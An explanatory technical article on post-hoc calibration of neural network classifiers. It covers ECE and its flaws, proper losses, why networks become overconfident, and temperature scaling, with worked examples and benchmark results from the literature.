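# Post-hoc calibration of neural network classifiers: correcting confidence without retraining

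## What does it mean for a classifier's confidence to be wrong?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "healthy", or assign a news story to one of twenty topics. A neural network classifier usually does this by giving every class a probability, and people act on those probabilities. A hospital might let software file the scans it classifies with a probability above 0.99 and send the rest to a doctor. If one in ten of the filed scans turns out to be misclassified, the hospital has a problem even if the network's overall accuracy is excellent.

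Post-hoc calibration corrects a classifier's inaccurate probabilities with little computation and no retraining. An engineer runs the trained network on labelled examples that it never trained on, then fits a small function that turns the original probabilities into ones that better match how often the network is right. A probability can be wrong in more than one sense, and what the function should correct depends on which sense is meant.

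The probabilities come out of the network's last step. For each input the network produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the first class, and its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it predicts, is 0.844. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 would raise the confidence to 0.980 without changing the predicted class. The softmax always produces positive numbers that sum to one, but its formula does not make them match how often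 the classifier is right.

### Calibration for one class and for all of them

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set the terms for most later work. They define perfect calibration by the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. This is a property of groups of predictions, since whether a single prediction is right or wrong can't show if 0.8 was the correct confidence.

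The condition covers only the class that the classifier picks. A stronger definition covers the whole probability vector: among all inputs that receive the vector q, each class k should occur with frequency q_k,

P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = q_k, for every class k and every vector q,

where f(X) is the classifier's output and Y the true class. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, illustrate the difference with a camera on a self-driving car. One classifier gives "no creature" 0.9, "person" 0.1 and "animal" 0. Another gives "no creature" 0.9, "person" 0 and "animal" 0.1. Any test that uses only the top probability treats these outputs as identical, although a car should probably respond to them differently.

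They also constructed a case in which a classifier passes the weaker test perfectly and is still wrong on every vector it produces. It outputs six different vectors, equally often. Each row below is one of them, and each cell gives the predicted probability of a class, followed by the frequency with which that class really occurs:

| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
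| 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row. The predicted class is right with frequency 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which averages to 0.6, so confidence matches accuracy. The classifier also passes a stricter check that takes each class separately. For example, two rows give class 1 a probability of 0.1, and class 1 occurs 20% of the time in one and never in the other, which averages to 10%. The errors appear only under a still stricter check, which compares the whole vector of predicted probabilities with the class frequencies in each row.

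*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and corrected with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number. A statistical test at the 1% level did not reject the hypothesis that the network's confidence was calibrated. The same kind of test, applied class by class, rejected calibration with p < 0.0001. The probabilities were systematically too high for one class and too low for another.

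Researchers mostly use the weaker definition because the stronger one is hard to check directly. Checking it would require many inputs that receive nearly the same vector of predicted probabilities, and with 100 or 1,000 classes almost no two inputs do. Unless a paper states otherwise, its calibration figures probably concern only the predicted class.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Confidence is a continuous number, so a test set rarely holds many predictions at exactly 0.83. The usual solution is to group predictions with similar confidence into bins, often 15 intervals of equal width. A reliability diagram then plots each bin's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right, against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier would lie on the diagonal. Bins below the diagonal are overconfident, and bins above it are underconfident. *Calibration in Deep Learning*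 (Wang, 2023), a survey, has these two reversed in its text. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap at confidence 0.3 may come from only a few inputs.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.95 and 40 at confidence 0.70. Of the 60, 51 are right, an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.10. Of the 40, 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05. Then

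ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

On average, confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points.

### What is wrong with ECE

If 30 of the 40 predictions at 0.70 were right instead of 26, that group would be underconfident by 0.05, and the ECE would still be 0.08. But if all 100 predictions were put into one wide bin, the average confidence would be 0.85, the accuracy would be 0.81, and the ECE would drop to 0.04. The ECE drops even though the classifier is the same, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other.

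Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data this effect works in one direction only: binning can hide calibration error and never adds any. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 15 bins put the error of a recalibrated network at about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the real figure was at least twice that. (Their main measure squares the gaps, but they found the same pattern for ECE.)

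With limited data, chance deviations have the opposite effect, which can be larger. They inflate ECE because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so the deviations add up instead of averaging out. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 20 predictions in the bin at 0.70, the bin's accuracy will typically miss 0.70 by about 0.08 through chance alone, and ECE counts a miss in either direction as miscalibration. With 2,000 predictions, the typical miss shrinks to 0.008. The worked example above has the same problem. If the 60 predictions at 0.95 were calibrated, 51 or fewer correct answers would be very unlikely. But 26 correct out of 40 is well within the range of chance for a true rate of 0.70, so that bin's contribution, a quarter of the measured 0.08, may be noise.

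*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) used simulations to measure how inaccurate estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) can be. The first simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier, with confidences distributed like those of a real CIFAR-10 network, and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins on samples of 200. Over a million repetitions, ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. For imperfect classifiers, ECE could be too high or too low, depending on the sample size and the number of bins. In a further simulation, reliably detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500 examples, only miscalibration above 10% could be reliably detected. Many test sets in medicine or specialised text classification are not that big, so a small difference in ECE between two methods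 on such a set is very weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

Equal-width bins make the problem worse because networks tend to be very confident. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the top one or two bins typically hold most of the predictions and so determine most of the score. They also found that the ranking of calibration methods changes drastically with the choice of measure. Bins with equal numbers of predictions help, and Roelofs and colleagues found them consistently less biased, but the score still depends on the number of bins.

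More recent estimators don't use bins. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a flexible correction to part of the data, then measure how much it improves the predictions on the rest under a suitable loss. In expectation, their estimate never exceeds the true calibration error. They describe binned ECE, by contrast, as biased, inconsistent (it need not approach the true value as data grow) and prone to overestimate the error.

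### Why papers report log loss and Brier score

ECE's other weakness is that a useless classifier can score perfectly, which better estimation would not fix. If 30% of patients have a disease, a program that outputs 0.3 for everyone is calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

In that form the trick is easy to catch, because accuracy collapses. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, built a version that accuracy cannot catch. They took a popular pretrained image network and kept its predicted classes, but replaced every confidence with one constant, the accuracy they had measured on 10,000 held-out ImageNet images. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes and tested on 40,000 further images:

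| Version of the network | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| With temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| With constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Judged by accuracy and ECE, the constant is by far the best method in the table. But it removes all information about which predictions to trust, as the last two columns show.

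Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the average of −log(probability given to the true class). In the three-class example above, with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is true and 3.17 if the third is. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability vector and the true label, written as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The same two cases give Brier scores of about 0.04 and 1.64.

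Log loss and Brier score are both proper losses, meaning their expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. Forecasting 0.7 gives an expected log loss of 0.61, forecasting 0.95 gives 0.93, and no forecast gives a lower loss than 0.7 does. ECE lacks this property. For this reason, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, gives log loss and Brier score more weight than ECE. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments, ranks methods by Brier score and uses ECE only as a diagnostic.

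One argument for preferring the Brier score to log loss is that log loss is infinite if the true class receives a probability of zero. Log loss is also very sensitive to small nonzero probabilities. In the constant-confidence experiment, about 1.31 of the log loss of 1.447 comes from the 15% of images that the network gets wrong, where the true class now receives a probability of roughly 0.00015. Much of the increase in log loss therefore comes from flattening the probabilities of the 999 classes the network didn't predict, which ECE ignores.

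Proper losses have their own drawback, since they do not measure calibration alone. One classifier can have a lower log loss than another because its probabilities are better calibrated or because it is better at telling the classes apart. Formally, the loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, and no correction of the outputs can remove the refinement error. Chidambaram and Ge therefore want papers to report a proper loss alongside a calibration measure. That seems right, because an ECE figure reported with only accuracy is weak evidence that a method works.

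### How networks become overconfident

Networks can be miscalibrated even though most of them train on log loss, which rewards true probabilities. This happens because the loss is computed on the training data, where a large network can eventually get nearly every example right.

If the first class is the true one in the earlier example with logits 4, 2 and 1, the prediction is already correct and the loss is 0.17. Doubling the logits lowers the loss to 0.02, and tripling them lowers it to 0.003. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it further by making the logits larger. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) splits the logits into a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a magnitude, and shows formally that for correctly classified examples a larger magnitude always means a lower loss. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration*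 (2022) likewise attributes overconfidence to a loss that keeps pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 after the classification error has reached zero.

Misclassified training examples would limit how large the logits grow. If the second class were the true one, the loss at logits 4, 2 and 1 would be 2.17, and doubling the logits would raise it to 4.02. As long as the training set contains enough such errors, very large logits increase the total loss. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, this limit disappears. The network still makes mistakes on new data, with the large logits it acquired in training. A network that is right on all of its training images and on three quarters of new ones has been pushed towards a confidence of 1, when about 0.75 would be correct on average.

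Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network, a standard deep design for images, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), error and log loss on test images both dropped immediately. Test error then fell further, from 29% to 27%, while test log loss rose. The network was picking the right class more often, but its probabilities were becoming less accurate. Someone who chose the final network by accuracy alone, as many people do, would have chosen one with poorer probabilities.

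The same paper reports which design choices go along with miscalibration. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially as residual networks got deeper or wider. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales signals inside the network to ease training, worsened a smaller network's calibration even though it slightly improved accuracy. More weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. These results fit the mechanism above, since bigger and less constrained networks can fit the training set more completely. But the authors wrote that they "cannot claim causality", and they varied these factors in only a few image networks.

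On the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, the 110-layer network had a 15-bin ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, an older five-layer design. Small differences in ECE could come from the binning, but this gap is too large for that. These results date from 2017, and Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that models pretrained in a single pass over very large datasets are often well calibrated without any correction.

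## How does a single temperature correct confidence?

Training tends to leave a network with larger logits than its accuracy on new data justifies, and the simplest remedy is to shrink them. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. Logits of 4, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 2 the same logits give 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, and at T = 10 they give 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. A temperature below 1 pushes the top probability towards 1, which is what an underconfident network needs. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

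An engineer trains the network as usual and then freezes its weights. She runs it once over the calibration set and stores the logits and the true labels. She then searches for the T that gives the lowest log loss on this stored data, without running the network again. The software divides the logits of every new input by that T. Alternatively, she can divide the weights and biases of the network's last layer by T, so that the corrected network takes no more computation to run than the original.

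It may seem odd to repair the network with log loss, since training on log loss made it overconfident in the first place. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, discuss this apparent paradox. The difference is that a single parameter, fitted to fresh examples, has very little room to overfit. (They add that overfitting may not be the whole story, because in some theoretical models calibration does not simply get worse as the number of parameters grows.)

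Temperature scaling raises the ratio between any two class probabilities to the power 1/T. In the example, the first class is 20 times as probable as the second at T = 1 and about 4.5 times as probable, the square root of 20, at T = 2. The method can therefore work without the logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same answer, which helps when a classifier returns only probabilities.

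### A fit worked by hand

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, the margin. A margin of m gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). Suppose that a classifier has a margin of 4 on every input, so that its confidence is always 0.982, but it is right only 88% of the time. Different temperatures give these results:

| T | Confidence | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
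| 1 | 0.982 | 0.498 |
| 1.5 | 0.935 | 0.387 |
| 2.01 | 0.880 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.433 |

The log loss is lowest where the confidence equals the accuracy, as it should be for a proper loss. The best T therefore has a closed form. The odds of being right are 0.88/0.12 = 7.33, the margin after scaling has to equal the logarithm of these odds, and so

T = 4 / ln(0.88/0.12) = 4 / 1.99 ≈ 2.

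Real networks have different margins on different inputs, so a single temperature is usually a compromise. Suppose half of the inputs are as above, and the other half have a margin of 2 (a confidence of 0.881) and the classifier is right on 80% of them. The first half alone would need T = 2.01 and the second half T = 1.44. The overall log loss is lowest at T = 1.79, which gives confidences of 0.90 and 0.75. The classifier is still slightly overconfident on the first half and is now underconfident on the second, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy has fallen from 0.091 to 0.035.

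In one idealised case, a single temperature removes all of the calibration error. Berta and colleagues, in their work on early stopping, studied two equally common classes whose margins z (the first class's logit minus the second's) follow normal distributions with means m and −m and the same standard deviation s. The true log-odds of the first class are then 2mz/s², while the network's are z. The two differ by the same factor at every margin, so dividing the logits by T = s²/(2m) corrects them exactly. If m and s are both 4, for instance, T is 2. If one class is more common than the other, the true log-odds also contain a constant, which changing the temperature cannot add.

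### What is true at the best temperature

The mathematics is simpler in terms of β = 1/T, by which the method multiplies the logits. For n calibration examples, with z_ik the logit of class k on example i and y_i the true class, the log loss is

L(β) = (1/n) Σ_i [ log Σ_k exp(β z_ik) − β z_i,y_i ]

and its derivative is

dL/dβ = (1/n) Σ_i [ (average logit under the scaled probabilities) − (logit of the true class) ].

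As Mattei and Loureiro show, the second derivative is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in β. It has no local minima in which a search could get stuck. If the network misclassifies at least one calibration example, there is exactly one best β. (Strictly, the true class's logit also has to be higher than the average logit over the calibration set as a whole, or the best β is zero or less. Any classifier worth calibrating meets this condition.)

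At the minimum the derivative is zero, so the logit of the true class equals, on average, the logit that the scaled probabilities predict. Mattei and Loureiro rewrite this condition in a more useful form:

dL/dβ = (1/β) × (observed log loss − expected log loss)

The expected log loss is what the loss would be if the scaled probabilities were the true ones. In the example with a constant margin of 4, a confidence of 0.982 implies an expected loss of 0.090, but the observed loss is 0.498. At T = 2.01, both are 0.367. Comparing the two losses on the calibration set is a quick way to check fitting code. If they still differ after fitting, the search has not reached the best T.

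The expected log loss of a prediction is its entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. For a given input, it always rises with T unless all the logits are equal. The three-class example has an entropy of 0.27 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. When Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, entropy fell steadily during training while the best temperature rose.

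Many other corrections would also raise the entropy, but one reason to use temperature scaling is that it changes the probabilities as little as possible. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the one closest to the network's original output is a temperature-scaled version of that output, provided that the original has a single most probable class and no zeros. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Other measures generally give other answers. Mattei and Loureiro illustrate the result with probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The closest distribution with an entropy of 0.9 is roughly 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62, at a temperature of 2.7.

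Guo and colleagues derived the method from a related principle. They looked for the least committal probabilities, meaning those with the highest total entropy on the calibration set, while requiring that the expected logit match the true class's logit on average. Temperature scaling is the only solution to this problem.

These results make temperature scaling a natural choice, but they do not imply that the corrected probabilities will be accurate. Errors in opposite directions can remain even when the average loss is matched, as the example with two margins shows. Mattei and Loureiro regard it as an open question why such a simple method performs so well.

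### Finding T in practice

A loss with one variable and one minimum should be easy to minimise. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) tried every temperature from 0.01 to 10 in steps of 0.01. Guo and colleagues reported that a standard solver needs about ten iterations, which take a fraction of a second.

Despite this, some widely used code has fitted the temperature poorly. Berta and colleagues surveyed public implementations and found that most apply L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to T rather than 1/T. As a function of T, the loss still has one minimum but is no longer convex, because it flattens out at high temperatures as the probabilities approach uniformity. They also found that the choice of step size sometimes made the results worse. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.tscaling*, part of the pytorch-ood library for detecting unfamiliar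 inputs, shows how this could happen, since it runs L-BFGS with a step size of 0.01 for at most 50 iterations. If each step covers 1% of the remaining distance to the optimum, 50 steps cover only about 40% of the original distance.

Berta and colleagues use bisection instead. The derivative of the loss is negative when β is too small and positive when β is too large, so checking its sign at the midpoint of a range rules out half of the range. They start with log β between −16 and 16 and halve the range 30 times, which locates log β to within about 0.00000003. They compared their code with four alternatives, including the original 2017 implementation, on the outputs of boosted decision trees for tabular data. Theirs was faster, and its test loss was equal or lower. Only the good implementations improved the Brier score compared with leaving the probabilities unchanged. A paper that finds little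 benefit from temperature scaling may therefore have tested a poorly fitted T. Their code is available in the Python package *Probmetrics* on PyPI.

Most people who calibrate tabular or text classifiers will probably encounter temperature scaling in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. Its user guide, *Probability calibration*, now includes the method, which users select with `method="temperature"`. The library takes the classifier's logits, or the logarithms of its probabilities, and finds the temperature that minimises log loss on held-out data. It adds a tiny constant to the probabilities before taking logarithms, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. The calibration class, *CalibratedClassifierCV*, still uses the older Platt scaling by default.

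By default, that class also retrains the classifier, which a user with a trained network may not want. It trains several new copies on different parts of the data, fits a temperature for each copy on the part that copy has not seen, and averages the resulting probabilities. This takes a lot of computation for a large network, and the class with the highest average probability may differ from the original network's prediction. *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn*, an account by the contributor who added the feature, reports that accuracy changed unexpectedly in early tests. The contributor suspected rounding errors or a bug in the optimiser before tracing the problem to the cross-validation. To keep an existing network, the user has to wrap it in scikit-learn's FrozenEstimator.

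The calibration set must then contain no training examples. A network that has learned its training set is right on nearly all of it, so its high confidence there looks justified, or even too low. A temperature fitted to those examples would leave the network overconfident on new data or make the overconfidence worse. Guo and colleagues say that the engineer can reuse the validation set from tuning the training settings. In the instructions for their code, *Temperature Scaling* (2017), Pleiss tells users to save that set and fit T on it. A new random split drawn after training would put training examples in the calibration set.

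Instead of minimizing log loss, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature at which the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy. In the example with two margins, this gives T = 1.69, compared with 1.79 for log loss, which gives more weight to inputs with large margins. On eight image networks, the two criteria produced similar temperatures and ECEs that differed by at most half a percentage point. Clarté and colleagues also constructed artificial classification problems in which their criterion is clearly better. For networks used in practice, the choice of criterion seems to matter less than whether the search for T converges.

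### When the calibration set contains no errors

The fit fails if the network classifies every calibration example correctly. Larger logits then always lower the loss, as they do late in training, so the best T is zero and the corrected network gives its predicted class a probability of 1. If the classes are perfectly predictable, this confidence is justified. More often, the calibration set is too small to contain a mistake. A network with 99% accuracy classifies all of 100 examples correctly about 37% of the time, and the fit would then make an overconfident network even more overconfident. Matching average confidence to accuracy fails in the same way, because the accuracy to match is 100%.

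One remedy is to require T to be at least 1, so that the corrected network is never more confident than the original. This prevents any correction of underconfidence, which is acceptable if the network is probably overconfident. Berta and colleagues instead mix the scaled probabilities with a uniform distribution, which receives a weight of 1/(N + 1) for N calibration examples. With 100 examples and ten classes, no confidence can then exceed about 0.991, however small T becomes. The weight approaches zero as N grows. Mixing slightly improved log loss on their tabular benchmark, so there is little reason to omit it.

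### How many examples are enough?

A single parameter needs little data. In the example with a constant margin of 4, the fitted T depends only on the accuracy in the calibration set, so ordinary sampling error determines how far off it will be. The table gives the range within one standard error:

| Calibration examples | Measured accuracy | Fitted T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.91 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
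| 1,000 | 0.87 to 0.89 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.875 to 0.885 | 1.96 to 2.05 |

With 100 examples to fit the temperature, the corrected confidence is typically off by about three percentage points, compared with ten before correction. With 1,000 examples, the error is about one point.

Experiments agree with this. Wang, Feng and Zhang varied the size of the calibration set from 1,000 to 5,000 images for three image datasets, and from 200 to 1,000 documents for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts on twenty topics. Temperature scaling reached a low ECE with only a small calibration set. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, needed more examples to do well. With the largest sets, these were the results for networks trained on ordinary log loss, averaged over five runs:

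| Dataset | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.82 | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.51 | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.19 | 19.5% | 1.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 4.18 | 20.8% | 3.1% |

The number of classes matters little because all classes share the same T. Guo and colleagues used 2,897 images, fewer than 15 per species, to calibrate networks that classify 200 species of birds, and ECE fell from 9.2% to 1.9%.

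Very accurate networks need more calibration examples because they make few mistakes. If a network is right 99% of the time, 1,000 examples contain about ten mistakes, give or take three. The corrected confidence will be off by about 0.3 percentage points. That is a third of the true error rate, which matters to someone who files scans automatically above a confidence of 0.99. A few hundred to a few thousand examples seem enough for most purposes, with the upper end for applications that depend on rare errors.

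### From Cox's test to the 2017 benchmark

According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox seems to have been the first to use this idea, in 1958, to test whether probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome are calibrated. Cox multiplied the log-odds of each forecast by β and estimated β from the outcomes. If the forecasts are calibrated, β is 1. An estimate between 0 and 1 means the forecasts "vary too much", in Cox's words, and an estimate above 1 means they don't vary enough. A network that needs T = 2 would have a β of 0.5 in Cox's test. Medical researchers still use versions of the test to check predictions about patients.

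In 1999 John Platt turned a similar formula into a method of correction. Platt worked with support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities. Platt scaling converts a score z into the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a z + b)))

and chooses a and b to minimise log loss. With b = 0 and a = 1/T this is temperature scaling for two classes. The extra parameter b shifts all the log-odds in the same direction. Suppose that a network gives a probability of 0.5 to a group of patients of whom only 30% are ill. The log-odds of 0.5 are zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero, so temperature scaling can't help these patients. Platt scaling can, with b = −0.85, although it will then also change some predictions. Platt fitted a and b to the training data itself and replaced the labels of 0 and 1 with slightly softer values to limit the overfitting.

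The use of a temperature in the softmax became common in deep learning after 2015, mostly as a way to train small networks to imitate large ones. Guo and colleagues then applied it to calibration in 2017 and, unaware of any earlier use for that purpose, presented it as the simplest extension of Platt scaling to many classes. Their benchmark is the main reason for its popularity. It covers six image datasets and three collections of documents, with 19 combinations of network and task in all. For each one they trained the network, fitted T by log loss on a validation set of roughly one thousand to 25,000 examples, and measured the results on a separate test set. ECE uses 15 bins. A selection:

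| Dataset and network | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.329 | 0.210 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| 20 Newsgroups, averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 0.795 | 0.739 |
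| Reuters news, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.102 | 0.099 |

(The averaging networks represent a document by the average of its word vectors.)

ECE fell in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception is the Reuters network, which was already well calibrated, and its change of 0.06 points on about 2,200 test documents is far too small to mean anything. Log loss fell in all 19 cases, which is better evidence than the ECE figures. Scaling by a single temperature reduced log loss by 30% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, but by only about 3% for the ImageNet network.

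The drop in ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% may understate how well temperature scaling worked in that case. If 10,000 test images were spread evenly over 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated network would still have an ECE of about 1.2% by chance. Real confidences bunch together, which makes that baseline somewhat lower, but much of the 1.26% could still be noise.

Temperature scaling has worked less well on other networks. One of the eight that Clarté and colleagues tested was RepVGG-A2, a more recent design, on CIFAR-100. Its ECE was 5.3%, about the same as the ImageNet network's above, but the temperature that minimized log loss was only 1.07 and left an ECE of 4.6%. Choosing T to match average confidence to accuracy gave T = 1.16 and an ECE of 4.4%. Average confidence was then about right, so most of the remaining error probably came from overconfidence on some predictions and underconfidence on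 others, and any change in T that reduces one increases the other.

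## Why does accuracy stay the same, and what else changes?

A badly fitted temperature can leave the confidence too high or too low, but it can't change the network's accuracy. Suppose class i has a higher logit than class j on some input, so z_i > z_j. Dividing both sides by a positive temperature T gives z_i/T > z_j/T, and because the exponential function is increasing, exp(z_i/T) > exp(z_j/T). The softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so p_i > p_j. Equal logits give equal probabilities. The classes are therefore in the same order at every positive temperature, so the predicted class and the five most probable classes don't change.

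The proof holds for any input, even a photograph from a camera that did not exist when the network was trained. Temperature scaling therefore leaves the error rate on any dataset unchanged, and in this exact sense it preserves the network's original generalisation. It does not guarantee calibration on new data. Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration and test sets come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ (dataset shift), the fitted temperature may be wrong for the test set.

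Accuracy depends only on the top class, but many decisions depend on whether a probability crosses a threshold. Suppose a doctor orders a further test whenever the probability of a disease exceeds 10%. A patient with a probability of 5% doesn't get the test. Temperature scaling with T = 2 raises that probability to 19%, so the doctor orders the test, although the predicted class is still "healthy".

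Temperature scaling also changes totals, such as the predicted share of patients who are ill. If a network gives 90% of patients a probability of 0.02 and the other 10% a probability of 0.9, the predicted share is 10.8%. At T = 2 these probabilities become 0.125 and 0.75, and the share rises to 18.8%. Mattei and Loureiro warn that such averages can move in unexpected directions. A higher temperature makes each prediction more even across the classes, but it can make the average over all inputs less even.

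### The only linear map that keeps every prediction

Temperature scaling is a special case of a larger family of corrections, which replace the logits z by Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants, one per class. One might hope to find a more flexible member of this family that also leaves the predictions alone. Mattei and Loureiro proved that there is none. If a linear map keeps the top class for every possible logit vector, then

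W = β I + 1αᵀ and b = γ1, with β > 0,

where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, α is any vector and γ is any number. The terms with α and γ add the same amount to every logit of an input, which the softmax ignores. What remains is multiplication by β, or temperature scaling with T = 1/β.

A short argument shows why. When all logits are zero, all classes tie for first place. The map has to keep the tie, so all the constants in b must be equal. Now take the logit vectors in which classes i and j share first place. These two classes must still tie afterwards, which is only possible if the gap between their new logits is a fixed multiple of the old gap, say β_ij (z_i − z_j). For three classes, the gap between classes 1 and 3 is the sum of the gaps between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3:

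β_13 (z_1 − z_3) = β_12 (z_1 − z_2) + β_23 (z_2 − z_3).

This can hold for all logits only if the three multiples are equal. The common multiple must be positive, since a negative one would reverse the order of the classes.

The theorem also covers maps that are linear in the log probabilities. But it requires the top class to stay the same for every possible logit vector, and a real network produces only some of them. A fitted matrix that fails this requirement can still leave every prediction on a particular test set unchanged. Nonlinear maps can also preserve every prediction, for example by dividing each input's logits by its own positive temperature.

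How much accuracy do the other maps cost in practice? Guo and colleagues report the test error of every method in their 2017 benchmark. Histogram binning and isotonic regression correct the probability of each class separately with a step function. Matrix scaling fits all of W and b, and vector scaling fits b and only the diagonal of W. A selection, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Original and temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
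| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 22.54 | 55.02 | 23.37 | 22.99 | 29.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.21 | 6.45 | 6.36 | 6.37 | 6.42 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 34.78 | 28.41 | 27.82 | 38.77 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 48.10 | 22.94 | 22.56 | did not converge |
| Reuters news, averaging network | 2.97 | 7.81 | 3.52 | 2.83 | 3.52 |
| Film reviews in five grades, TreeLSTM | 49.50 | 49.91 | 48.55 | 49.77 | 48.51 |

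Histogram binning more than doubled the classification error on ImageNet and on the bird photographs. It fits a separate step function to each of the hundreds of classes, so it can change how the classes rank for a given input. Matrix scaling raised the error by 7.5 to 11 percentage points on all five CIFAR-100 networks. Isotonic regression never raised the error by more than 0.9 points. Vector scaling raised it in ten of the 19 cases and lowered it in eight, always by less than 0.7 points, and left it unchanged in one.

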